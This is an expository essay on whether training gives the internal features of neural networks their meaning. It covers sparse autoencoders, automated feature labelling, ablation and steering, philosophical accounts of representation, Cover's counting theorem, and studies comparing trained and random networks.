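# Whether training gives a neural network's internal features their meaning

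## What a feature is, and what it would be for one to mean something

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a text or a picture, into an output through a very large number of small calculations. The rules it follows come from training on examples, not from a programmer, so the people who build a network usually cannot say how it arrives at a given output. Researchers in the field of interpretability try to find out, and they often describe individual parts of a network as standing for particular things, such as dogs or the Golden Gate Bridge. Philosophers have long argued over what would make such a description true of any system, living or built, and how much that depends on the system's history of learning.

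### Activations, weights and training

A language model takes in text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for every possible next token. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vector through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result to it; researchers call the running total the residual stream. Activations are the numbers the network computes for a particular text. Weights are the numbers it multiplies activations by, and they stay the same for every input.

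Training sets the weights, which start out random, by a procedure called gradient descent. The training program runs the model on some text and computes the loss, a measure of how little probability the model gave to the tokens that actually came next. It then works out whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the loss, moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers it, and goes on to more text. *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, an explainer from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, points out that the mathematics of the trained network is understood, since each neuron does simple arithmetic, but why that arithmetic results in the network's behaviour is not. Gradient descent includes no instructions about dogs or bridges. If some part of a network comes to stand for dogs, it does so because sorting inputs that way helped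 predict tokens.

### Features and sparse autoencoders

A feature is a neuron, or a direction in a network's activations, treated as one unit that can be more or less active. A neuron is a single computing unit inside a layer, and its activation is one number. A direction involves many units. Multiplying each number in the layer's activation vector by a set amount and adding the products gives a measure of how far the vector points in that direction. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) uses the word "feature" for both, but acknowledges that researchers disagree sharply about what features are.

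Researchers came to favour directions because single neurons looked hard to understand. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023) cites a neuron in the early image-recognition network Inception v1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. The usual explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a model holds more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap and each neuron takes part in many of them (*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, 2026).

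The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for pulling the overlapping features apart. An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its own input, and "sparse" means that only a few of its internal units are active at a time. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, write it in two lines:

z = σ(xW_enc + b_enc)

x̂ = zW_dec + b_dec

Here x is the language model's activation vector at one layer, and z is a much longer list with one number for each feature. The function σ sets most of those numbers to zero, and x̂ is the reconstruction of x from the few features that remain. W_enc and W_dec are tables of weights and the two b's are offsets; training adjusts all four so that x̂ is close to x. The SAEs Gur-Arieh and colleagues examined in Gemma-2, a small open model from Google, have about 16,000 or 65,000 features each.

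Every feature has one column of W_enc and one row of W_dec. The encoder column reads from the model by determining which activations turn the feature on. The decoder row writes back into the model, since it is the vector the feature adds to the residual stream when it is on. Earlier work usually identified a feature with its decoder row alone. Liu and Deng treat it as the pair because reading and writing are distinct operations, and a feature may be interpretable on one side but not the other. The reading side concerns the feature's triggering conditions, which are the inputs or circumstances in which it becomes active, while the writing side concerns its downstream effects on later computation and the output.

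For example, a toy model might have vectors of three numbers and a feature that becomes active on passages about lighthouses. The feature's encoder column is (1, 1, 0), its offset is −1, and σ turns negative numbers into zero. At the word "lamp" in a story about a lighthouse keeper, the model's activation vector is (2, 1, 0), so the feature's activation is 2 + 1 + 0 − 1 = 2. At a word in a soup recipe, the vector is (0, 0.5, 2) and the sum is −0.5, so σ makes the activation zero. If the feature's decoder row is (0.8, 0.6, 0), it contributes 2 × (0.8, 0.6, 0) = (1.6, 1.2, 0) at "lamp".

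### Labelling, ablation and steering

An SAE identifies the lighthouse feature only as a numbered entry in z, so somebody has to work out what it responds to. Because there are tens of thousands of features per layer, researchers leave this job to another language model. This is called automated labelling. In the usual routine, as Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe it, researchers run the original model over a large body of text, pick out the passages on which the feature is most active, add some on which it is less active, and ask the second model what the passages have in common. For the invented lighthouse feature, the answer might be "text about lighthouses".

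Researchers then score the description by how well it predicts activation. In *DLM-Scope* (2026), a judge model first writes a description from marked examples and then picks the unmarked passages on which the feature should be active. The score is the share of its choices that are correct. This score depends a good deal on which passages are used. A description as broad as "things by the sea" would score well for the lighthouse feature if the inactive passages were all recipes. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) therefore adds harder passages, on which the feature is inactive but another feature with a similar decoder row is active, and has two language models test each other's descriptions.

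How closely such scores agree with human judgement depends on the method. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) reports a rank correlation with human scores of 0.69 for fuzzing, which tests whether a description helps a model tell which tokens activate the feature. The correlation was 0.60 for simulation, in which a model predicts the strength of activation token by token, and 0.59 for detection, in which a model identifies only which passages activate the feature. Perfect agreement would be 1, so these methods are usable but imperfect substitutes for human scoring. All three score how well a description captures what activates a feature and do not measure the feature's effects.

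Researchers learn about a feature's effects by intervening on it. One intervention is ablation, which means switching the feature off. Liu and Deng set z_i, the activation of feature i, to zero and leave everything else in the computation as it was, which amounts to subtracting the feature's contribution from the residual stream. In the toy model, this would mean subtracting (1.6, 1.2, 0) at the word "lamp". If the probability of "beam" as the next word then fell, the feature had been raising it, since nothing else had changed.

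Steering means forcing a feature up. Clamping the lighthouse feature at 10 instead of 2 adds 8 × (0.8, 0.6, 0), or (6.4, 4.8, 0), and the model might then turn an unrelated sentence towards rocks and fog. Gur-Arieh and colleagues use steering to test descriptions of features. They have a model continue open-ended prompts such as "I think" while they force up the described feature, then repeat this with each of two random features. A judge model must then pick the set of continuations that matches the description. Steering too strongly ruins the text, so they adjust the strength until the model's predictions differ from its normal ones by a fixed amount.

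### The carrier and what it carries

Suppose the lighthouse feature passes all of these tests. That doesn't settle whether it means lighthouses, though the field's vocabulary makes this easy to miss. The essay *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* collects passages from a well-known 2020 article by Chris Olah and colleagues in which "feature" sometimes names a part of the network ("features are connected by weights") and sometimes a property of the picture, such as a cat's eyes and whiskers. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, recommend that researchers keep the two apart, as philosophers do. The vehicle, or carrier, is the internal component that does the representing, and the content is the condition in the world that it represents. The lighthouse feature's carrier is a column and a row of numbers. Researchers can find it,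 measure it and switch it off without settling what its content is, or whether it has any.

The content of an internal state is what the state is about and can be right or wrong about. On the loosest notion of representation, a state represents anything with which it reliably varies. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, find this notion common and useful in machine learning, but it has the odd consequence that heart rate represents excitement and effects represent their causes. More importantly, it doesn't allow a state to be wrong, as content requires. Baker and colleagues imagine a person in prism glasses that flip the image entering the eyes, who reaches to the left for something on the right. The person's visual system seems to have misrepresented where the thing is, yet its states depend on the scene as reliably as anyone else's and carry as much information about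 it.

This standard is also too loose to determine exactly what a feature represents. If a cell in the visual cortex responds to a bright patch beside a dark one, its activity varies with edges in the image, the boundaries of objects and bits of texture, so by this standard it represents all of them.

The lighthouse feature might also activate on a passage about a water tower on a headland. If its content is lighthouses, that activation is an error. But if its content is whatever activates it, then its content includes water towers on headlands, and no activation could ever be an error. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. For a feature to be about lighthouses, it must be possible for a passage to activate it without fitting its content. If everything that activates the feature fits by definition, describing its content adds nothing to a list of what activates it.

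Automated labelling cannot supply a standard for when a feature is active in error. If the description "text about lighthouses" fails to predict the feature's activation on the water tower, the description's score falls, but the activation is never counted as the feature's mistake. That is reasonable if the aim is to predict activations, but it means that a high score is evidence about when a feature is active, not about whether it was ever active in error.

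Correlation alone can't separate correct activations from mistaken ones. Baker and colleagues consider a brain area that responds to faces and also, for the sake of argument, to electrical outlets that look like faces. The area represents faces-or-outlets if we go only by the correlations, but its response to an outlet is an error if its task is to recognise other people. Training is the obvious place to look for such a task in a language model.

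### Neurons or directions

Researchers also disagree about which units to study as carriers of meaning. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire renewed the case for single neurons in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay Cammarata calls a working hypothesis. The essay argues that the field misread its best-known evidence for superposition. Cammarata retrained Inception v1 with later improvements to its architecture, keeping its size and training data the same, and found 99 to 100% of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret. For the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata counts each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate poles, and estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job and about another 7% have two related jobs.

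On this account, much of what looked like an arbitrary mixture in a neuron's responses grew by association. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and ended up active on "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata now holds that even the neuron for cats and cars responds to a V shape that both have in common, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article on the essay.

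Anthropic published a related argument in November, based on what neurons contribute to the residual stream. Each neuron in an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block adds one fixed vector to the stream, multiplied by the neuron's activation. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined these additions and checked their readings by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, is active both on a prompt about a password-cracking tool and on a prompt about the author of the fourth Gospel. It promotes the token "John" in both cases, for John the Ripper and John the evangelist, though it looks polysemantic if judged only by its triggers. The automated description of those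 triggers does not mention the name. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, add that such neurons steer a model about as well as trained methods do, but usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

Other work supports parts of this picture. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons are as sparse a set of units as SAE features. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the expert blocks of one Qwen model, and the loss rose by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) used that rise as the limit in tests of 23 open models. It found that larger models need a smaller share of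 their neurons for each token but a larger number, about 14,000 in the smallest Gemma 3 model and 286,000 in the largest. These counts are relevant to how many neurons an explanation of one prediction must cover, but they don't show whether each neuron has a single job.

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, also from Anthropic, still hold the older view and describe the neurons as polysemantic. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, takes a middle position and expects superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons. There is also reason to doubt that a direction stands for one concept. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single steering vector that steers a model towards four different tasks at four different strengths. If a direction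 stood for one concept, steering more strongly along it should increase the same effect.

This dispute is partly about content. Whether the Inception neuron responds to one kind of thing or two depends on whether its triggers are described as V shapes or as cats and cars, and its recorded activations fit both descriptions. Cammarata accepts that the percentages depend on what counts as "one thing", and Tigges and colleagues make the same point about the word "polysemantic". Williams and colleagues doubt that there has to be one true way to divide a network, since biologists study cells, organs and whole animals without asking which level is the real one. Whether a neuron or a direction carries the content, the problem of what gives it that content is the same.

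### Training and triggering

Williams and colleagues list several things that might determine what a vector in a network represents: its relation to inputs, to outputs, to training examples, or to other internal states. The list raises the question of whether training gives a feature its content. A network with random weights also has neurons and directions, and some texts activate them more than others. Training changes which groupings of inputs the network responds to, and the philosopher Robert Brandom has examined a proposal that only systems that learn their groupings this way are candidates for thought. But a learned response might have no more meaning than an unlearned one, or training might ensure that a feature is about something without determining what it is about.

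The other question is whether what activates a feature is enough to give it meaning. Two features could become active on exactly the same passages about lighthouses but differ in their effects. Ablating one might make the model less likely to go on to ships, rocks and lamps, while ablating the other changes nothing because no later part of the network responds to it. An automated label based on what activates them would be the same for both. If only the feature with effects means anything, then a feature's meaning depends partly on its effects, and we need to ask what kind of effect counts.

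## Systems that can learn many groupings

Iron rusts in damp air but not in dry air, so in the loosest sense of the word it classifies its surroundings. Brandom (2008), in *How Analytic Philosophy Has Failed Cognitive Science*, uses this example to show how common such classification is. A stable tendency to respond differently to different stimuli is called a reliable differential response, and nearly every physical object has many such tendencies. If having one amounted to thinking, nearly everything would think, which Brandom considers unacceptable in a scientific account of the mind.

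The same comparison applies to neural networks. The lighthouse feature reliably responds differently to different texts, and anyone who takes that response as a sign of content needs to explain how it differs from the way iron rusts.

### The proposed restriction

The classical British empiricists required the response to be a sentient state, something the system feels. They then owed an account of sentience in scientific terms, which has proved hard to give. Brandom describes another way out, open to philosophers such as Fred Dretske and Jerry Fodor, who explain representation by the information a response carries about its stimuli. They can restrict their theory to flexible systems. A flexible system could come to encode many different groupings of stimuli, and learning decides which ones it acquires. As an argument, the proposal runs like this:

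1. Whatever responds reliably in different ways to different stimuli sorts those stimuli into groups.
2. Iron does this, and iron does not think.
3. So reliable differential response is not enough for thought.
4. Iron's responses are fixed, whereas a thinking system could have come to sort stimuli in many other ways and learned to sort them as it does.
5. So only flexible systems are candidates for thought.

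The first three steps show that the iron lacks something, but not what it lacks. Step 4 gives one difference between iron and thinkers, but there are many others (iron isn't alive, for example), so the conclusion also depends on the assumption that this difference is the one that matters. Brandom reports the restriction as a way to exclude iron and does not consider it sufficient for using concepts.

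Iron's responses are also not entirely fixed, since a coat of paint changes the surroundings in which a railing rusts. But the railing hasn't learned anything, because its rusting in the wrong place did not cause it to be painted. Brandom mentions that the classical American pragmatists understood learning as a feedback loop, in which a creature tests a result, acts, tests again and stops when the result is right, and that they saw the same loop in evolution. Without some such account of learning, a restriction to systems that can learn many groupings would not exclude painted iron.

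### Counting groupings

Some systems are more flexible than others, and flexibility can be measured exactly for a simple device called a linear threshold unit. The unit multiplies each input number by a weight, adds the products and an adjustable offset (the bias), and responds if the total is above zero. With two inputs, every stimulus is a point in a plane, and the unit responds to the points on one side of a straight line. Changing the weights moves the line.

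There are 2^N ways to divide N stimuli into those that get a response and those that don't. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, gives the number of these groupings that a unit can make:

C(N, d) = 2 Σ_{k=0}^{d−1} binom(N−1, k)

Here d is the number of adjustable weights, including the bias, and binom(N−1, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from N−1. The formula holds for points in general position, which in a plane means no three lie on one line.

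Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, derives the formula by adding one point at a time. If a line that produces a given grouping of the existing points can pass through the new point, shifting the line slightly can put the new point on either side, so that grouping becomes two. Otherwise, the new point can only go on one side, and the grouping remains one. Making the line pass through a given point uses one degree of freedom, so the number of groupings that double is C(N, d−1). This gives C(N+1, d) = C(N, d) + C(N, d−1), and applying this rule repeatedly gives the sum above.

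In a plane, where d = 3, a unit can make all 8 groupings of three points. If a fourth point is added, it can go in either group for six of these groupings but in only one group for the other two, so the unit can make 14 of the 16 possible groupings of four points. If the points are the corners of a square, the two missing groupings are the ones that put diagonally opposite corners together. With ten points, the same unit can make only 92 of the 1,024 possible groupings, but a unit with ten weights can make them all.

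Cover takes 2d points as the natural capacity of a unit with d weights, because the unit can make exactly half of all groupings of that many points. A unit with three weights, for example, can make 32 of the 64 groupings of six points. A unit with many weights can make almost all groupings of slightly fewer than 2d points, but almost none of the groupings of slightly more.

Cover and Efron credit Steiner with proving this geometric result in two and three dimensions in 1826, long before learning machines existed. When the result is applied to learning, each stimulus divides the space of possible weights into a part where the unit responds to that stimulus and a part where it doesn't. N stimuli divide the space into C(N, d) regions, one for each grouping, and learning moves the weights from region to region.

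The number of weights measures flexibility only for devices of this kind. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) gives the example of the curves sin(αx), which have a single adjustable number, α. For any number n, there is a set of n points that these curves can divide in every possible way. So flexibility has to be measured by the groupings a system can reach, however many adjustable parts it has.

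### Training one unit twice

Suppose a threshold unit with three weights has to sort a tomato, a brick, a pea and a leaf. Its input x is a list of three numbers: a constant 1 for the bias, then 1 or 0 for red or not red, then 1 or 0 for round or not round. After each object, a training program changes the weights w by the rule

w ← w + η(y − ŷ)x

where y is the correct answer (1 for a response, 0 for none), ŷ is the unit's own answer, and η is the size of the step, here 1. A right answer makes y − ŷ zero and leaves the weights alone. Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, a learning machine of the late 1950s, used a rule of this kind. The table gives the weights after each object in two separate trainings, both starting from (0, 0, 0).

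| Object | Input x | Weights when training for "red" | Weights when training for "round" |
|---|---|---|---|
| tomato | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |
| brick | (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 1) |
| pea | (1, 0, 1) | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 1) |
| leaf | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 1) |

The total for the tomato is 0, so the unit doesn't respond. It should respond in both trainings, so the rule adds (1, 1, 1) to the weights. The total for the brick is then 1 + 1 + 0 = 2, and the unit responds. This is correct for "red" but a mistake for "round", so in the "round" training the rule subtracts (1, 1, 0), which leaves (0, 0, 1). In the "red" training, the unit wrongly responds to the pea, where the total is again 2, so the rule subtracts (1, 0, 1), which leaves (0, 1, 0). A second pass through the four objects produces no more corrections in either training.

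With weights (0, 1, 0), the trained unit responds to the tomato and the brick. With weights (0, 0, 1), it responds to the tomato and the pea. The starting weights, the objects, their order and the rule were the same both times, so the difference comes entirely from the answers the training program supplied. The unit could not have learned to respond to things that are red or round but not both, which is one of the two groupings missing from the count of 14. If the program supplied answers for that grouping, the rule would keep correcting the weights forever.

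In both trainings the unit classified the leaf correctly without any correction, but the other three objects had not determined that answer. Weights of (2, 2, −3) give the same answers as (0, 1, 0) on the tomato, the brick and the pea, but respond to the leaf. Cover calculated how often this happens. For a unit with three weights, 6 of the 8 groupings of three points allow either answer for a fourth, and 20 of its 92 groupings of ten points allow either answer for an eleventh. For a unit with ten weights, 1,022 of the 1,024 groupings of ten points do. The flexibility that lets a unit learn any grouping of its training examples also means that those examples determine very little about how it classifies anything else. Cover's calculation assumes that the groupings are random and ignores the tendency of real categories to cluster.

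### Networks that fit arbitrary labels

Something similar happens in networks with over a million weights. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, gave a random class to every training picture in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes such as cats and trucks. A network with about 1.65 million weights learned the random class of every training picture. It classified 9.78% of new pictures correctly, where guessing would give 10%. When trained on the true classes, the same network also learned the class of every training picture, and it classified about 85.75% of new ones correctly. A larger network was trained on over a million ImageNet pictures, each randomly given one of 1,000 classes, and learned the classes of 95.20% of the pictures.

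Networks fitted the random labels with the same training settings, and training took longer by only a small factor. They also fitted labels attached to pictures of pure noise. Zhang and colleagues then proved that a two-layer network with 2n + m weights can produce any labelling, and therefore any grouping, of n stimuli, if each stimulus is a list of m numbers.

The result troubled learning theorists, who had usually explained success on new data by saying that a learner can fit only a limited range of patterns. The networks' success on random labels also counts against a defence that Sterkenburg and colleagues say could have been offered for this view, that gradient descent reaches only a small and simple part of what a large network could compute in principle. The same result supports the flexible-systems proposal, since it means that the flexibility of these networks isn't just theoretical.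 *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues, 2017) defines a learner's effective capacity as the set of functions that its training procedure can reach on at least one dataset. This definition comes close to stating exactly what it means to be "capable of coming to encode" many groupings.

Arpit and colleagues also found that networks treat real and random data differently. They trained a network 100 times, each time from a new random start and for a single pass through the data. With real data, the network consistently got some examples right and others wrong across runs. With random inputs, the examples were all about equally hard, as they would be if the network had to memorise each one separately. They conclude that networks learn simple shared patterns first and memorise afterwards, so the ability to fit random data doesn't show that networks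 memorise when there is a pattern to learn.

A network can learn something about pictures even when it is trained to sort them by random labels. Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020), in *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, proved, under simplifying assumptions about the inputs, that the first layer's weights come to vary along the same axes as the data. In their experiments, this often helped a network learn a second set of pictures faster, though in some set-ups it learned more slowly because its later layers had become too specialised in the random labels.

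Other researchers have used random data to measure how much a network can store. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained language models on random data, which offers nothing to generalise from, and put the capacity of GPT-style models at about 3.6 bits per weight. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.78 bits per weight for a different family of models on random labels. Cover's capacity of two yes-or-no labels per weight is roughly 2 bits. The three figures come from different tasks, and their wide spread suggests that flexibility depends on the kind of model and what it has to store, as well as on its size.

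In a follow-up study, *Memorization in image classification*, Attri and Guth (2026) trained 20 networks from different random starting weights on the same random labels for CIFAR-10. The networks came to agree almost perfectly on the training images, but on new images they grew more confident and disagreed more with one another as training went on. Twenty networks trained on the true labels disagreed little on either set. The random labels therefore determined how the networks classified the training images, while the starting weights strongly influenced how they classified other images, much as Cover's calculation would suggest.

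A network trained on random labels has the flexibility the proposal requires, and it learned how to sort its inputs. But the training pictures in each class have nothing in common except that they were assigned to it at random. If the network puts a new picture of a frog in one of these classes, it can't have made a mistake, because no class would have been correct. So if content requires the possibility of error, the training labels don't give the network's response to the frog any content.

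### Thermostats, toads and frozen weights

A household thermostat switches the heating on when the temperature falls below the dial setting. Turning the dial lets it divide any ten temperatures into "on" and "off" in 11 of the 1,024 possible ways. But a person turns the dial, so the thermostat changes without learning, and the restriction excludes it. A modified thermostat could move its setting up a notch whenever somebody turns the heating on by hand and down a notch whenever somebody turns it off. It would then learn from corrections, by the same rule as the threshold unit with only its bias left to adjust. Either this thermostat is a candidate for thought, or 11 groupings are too few to count as "many". Cover's formula can measure the difference between 11 and 1,024, but it gives no reason to set the minimum for "many" at any particular number between them.

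The learning thermostat suggests that the restriction lets in too much, but innate responses suggest that it also keeps out too much. Suppose a toad hatches with a detector for small moving things, snaps at whatever sets it off, and never changes this response through experience. If the toad snaps at a rolling pellet, most people would say that it has made a mistake, without first asking whether it had learned to snap. A defender of the restriction can reply that the toad's detector represents prey without being a case of thought. This reply is reasonable, but it gives up flexibility as a condition on content in general, which is the condition that matters for features.

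The defender could also appeal to the pragmatists and count evolution as a kind of learning. Toads with badly tuned detectors left fewer descendants, so the population changed. The flexible system is then the lineage, which could have evolved other detectors. The individual toad inherits its detector and cannot alter it, so the flexibility lies in the detector's past.

The difference between a system's past and its present is clearer in a network with weights set by hand. Someone could set a threshold unit's weights to (0, 1, 0) and get exactly the responses that training for "red" produced. If the restriction requires that the system actually learned its grouping, only the trained unit qualifies, even though the two units now behave identically. If it requires only that the system could learn, both qualify, because the training program would work equally well on either. Brandom's wording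 includes both conditions, and ordinary cases of learning don't require choosing between them.

Language models in everyday use make the choice harder to avoid. Their developers froze the weights after training, so the models keep the groupings they learned but no longer learn by changing their weights. They can still pick up a new way of sorting from examples in a prompt, which alter their activations. Somebody with a copy of the weights could resume the training, or leave those weights unchanged and train a small set of additional ones, called an adapter. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports that an adapter on one small language model stored random sequences at about 2 bits per adapter weight, possibly less than its full capacity. A frozen model with an adapter can therefore still acquire new and quite arbitrary responses.

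Whether that makes the frozen model flexible depends on what counts as part of it. In Arpit and colleagues' definition, effective capacity belongs to a learning procedure, which includes the training method as well as the network. Deleting the training program would remove that flexibility without changing any number in the model. Similarly, if a caretaker repaints railings wherever they have rusted, the railings and the caretaker together can be counted as a system that learns. It seems more accurate to say that a frozen model has certain dispositions now and a history of learning them. A theory on which its features get their content from learning must then rely on that history.

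A theory that restricts meaning to systems that can learn many groupings would also need another way to explain why one feature is about lighthouses and another about bridges. This flexibility is a property of a whole system, or of a system together with its training, so if a trained network qualifies, every feature in it is part of a qualifying system. That includes features that respond to nothing anyone can describe and features that have no effect on the output.

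Brandom's own reservation would remain even if these cases could be settled. On Brandom's view, a response that only sorts things is a label, while a description also has further consequences, and learning a response doesn't turn it from a label into a description. *Inferentialism, Normative Pragmatism, and Metalinguistic Expressivism* (Brandom 2018) compares a photocell with a parrot trained to squawk "That's red" at red things. We can infer from either one's response that something red is present, and the parrot's training makes no difference to that. Learning to respond to combinations of things one can already tell apart, such as "red or round but not both", is for Brandom "only the mastery of compound labels". This would also apply to the threshold unit, which could learn that grouping if it were given a second layer.

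## What trained networks have that random networks lack

An untrained neural network already responds more to some inputs than to others. If features get their content from learning, an untrained network's features have none, and we might expect them to look different from a trained network's. Researchers have compared the two several times, first in image-recognition networks and later in language models, and the difference has often been harder to find than they expected.

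### Number and face units in untrained vision networks

One early dispute was about counting. Nasr and colleagues trained a network to recognise objects in photographs and then showed it 336 pictures of between 1 and 30 dots. They called a unit number-selective if its response varied significantly with the number of dots but not between three sets of pictures that differed in the dots' size, shape and spacing. In the layer they examined, 3,601 of 37,632 units (9.6%) met both criteria. Each of these units responded most to one number and less to numbers further from it, much like neurons in the prefrontal cortex of monkeys. The network seemed to have acquired a sense of number without being trained to count.

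Zhang and Wu (2020), in *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks*, ran the same test on the same network with random weights, and 12.8% of the units passed. They then repeated both tests with more than the seven pictures that Nasr and colleagues had used for each combination of number and picture set. With 20 pictures per combination, the share of number-selective units in the trained network fell to about 2%, and with 80 it fell to zero. The share in the random network also fell quickly. But when Zhang and Wu trained a network specifically to identify the number of dots in a picture, 68.4% of its units passed, and about 60% still passed with 100 pictures per combination.

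A unit passes this test only if it shows no significant response to the other differences between the pictures. Using more pictures makes the test harder to pass, because they reveal even a slight sensitivity to dot size. The units that dropped out may therefore have responded to both number and other things, which would still be a reason not to say they represent number. Even the network that Zhang and Wu trained to count had learned something narrower than number. Its accuracy fell from 95.6% to 64.2% when they increased the variation in object size by 50%.

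*Spontaneous representation of numerosity zero in a deep neural network* reports that units in untrained networks also tend to respond most strongly to numbers at the ends of the tested range, while units in a network trained on objects more often respond most strongly to numbers in between. A unit that responds most strongly to 30 dots in a test that stops at 30 may simply respond more strongly the more dots there are.

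A similar dispute arose about faces. In *Face-selective neurons arise spontaneously in untrained deep neural networks* (2020), Song, Baek and colleagues shuffled the weights of AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, and reported units that responded selectively to faces. In *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks* (2021), Baek, Song and colleagues gave 100 copies of AlexNet new random weights and found an average of 250 face-selective units among the 43,264 in the last layer they examined. At the significance level they used, chance would account for at most about 43. The units responded more to whole faces than to scrambled ones, and more to faces than to other images in four sets of pictures not used to select them. Baek and colleagues concluded that random wiring may be enough for a primitive form of face selectivity.

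In *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity*, Dipani and Ratan Murty (2026) applied a stricter test to artificial networks. To count as face-selective, a unit had to respond much more strongly to faces than to each of the other categories, and its preference had to hold for a second set of images. They ran the same test for bodies and scenes. Trained networks reliably contained units that passed, but none of 20 untrained networks did. A looser threshold picked out some units in the untrained networks, but their preferences did not consistently hold for the second set of images.

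Part of this disagreement is about what "selective" means. Dipani and Ratan Murty point out that a unit that responds only to faces and one that responds to nearly everything, but slightly more to faces, both fit the usual definition. Even in trained networks, face-selective units respond differently from the face area of the human brain. On a shared set of 515 photographs, the face area's responses correlated almost perfectly between people, while the best network fell short of that correlation by 0.32.

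A unit can also respond to number before training without being one the network later uses to count. In *Learning-induced reorganization of number neurons and emergence of numerical representations*, Mistry, Strock and colleagues (2023) took a network trained on objects and taught it to name the number of dots in a picture, from 1 to 9. Its accuracy rose from 13.1%, close to guessing, to 99.6%. Of the units in its last layer that had been selective for number alone, only 2.9% kept their preferred number. Switching off the units that had kept their preferences left the network counting just as well, while switching off all the other units in that layer made it much worse. Because the network had already been trained on objects, the result concerns the effect of training in counting specifically, rather than of training a random network.

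### Descriptions of features in random language models

Sparse autoencoders give language models a similar test. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on models from the Pythia family, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They compared five versions of each model:

- the ordinary trained model
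- a model in which they replaced all the weights with random numbers, matched to the average and spread of each table of trained weights
- a model randomised in the same way except for its embeddings (the vectors that stand for each token at the input) and the table that converts its final vectors into predictions
- the "step-0" model, with the weights Pythia had before any training
- a control with trained weights, in which each token's embedding was replaced by fresh random noise every time the token occurred

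In the control, the word "lamp" enters the network as a different vector each time it occurs, so no feature can respond to it consistently. In the other four versions, it always enters as the same vector.

Heap and colleagues sampled 100 features from each SAE, generated descriptions of them automatically, and scored the descriptions by fuzzing. For the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The SAEs also reconstructed the random models' activations about as well as the trained one's. In the smallest models, descriptions of features from the random versions scored noticeably lower, but the gap was smaller in larger models.

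One possible explanation is that text already has the structure an SAE looks for. Suppose an activation vector x is the sum of a few active features, so that x = zD, where z lists how active each feature is and D is a table of their directions. If a layer multiplies x by a table of random weights W, the result is

xW = zDW

The list z stays the same while the directions change from D to DW, and an SAE can find the new directions just as it could have found the old ones. Real layers do more than multiply, but in small artificial examples, Heap and colleagues found that random networks with nonlinear steps also preserved this structure and sometimes seemed to increase it. They leave open which of these effects matters more in language models.

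A random network can therefore have a feature for a word simply because the word was in the input. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and a standard analysis reported brain regions that responded to social emotions. The paper gives a related example using BERT, an early language model, with random weights. A simple classifier trained on its activations could predict, better than by guessing, whether a sentence from a film review was positive. The words of a review are evidence of its sentiment, and enough of that evidence survives the random layers for the classifier to use, so the classifier's success doesn't show that BERT had worked out the sentiment.

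### How widely a feature is spread

Heap and colleagues did find a difference when they measured how many different tokens activated a feature. For each feature, they took the passages on which it was most active and worked out p_t, the share of its total activation that fell on token t. They then computed the entropy of these shares:

H = −Σ p_t log p_t

If the lighthouse feature were active only on the token "lighthouse", its entropy would be zero. If its activation were divided equally between "lighthouse", "keeper", "lamp" and "beam", its entropy would be 2 bits. In the trained models, entropy increased from layer to layer, so later features depended less on any particular token. In the random models, entropy was usually lower and did not increase in this way.

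Only the trained models had features that were active on a wide range of tokens and still matched their descriptions. Features in the noise control also had high entropy, with activations scattered over many tokens, but their descriptions were poor, so high entropy alone is not a sign of learning. In the random models, descriptions tended to fit worse when more tokens activated a feature.

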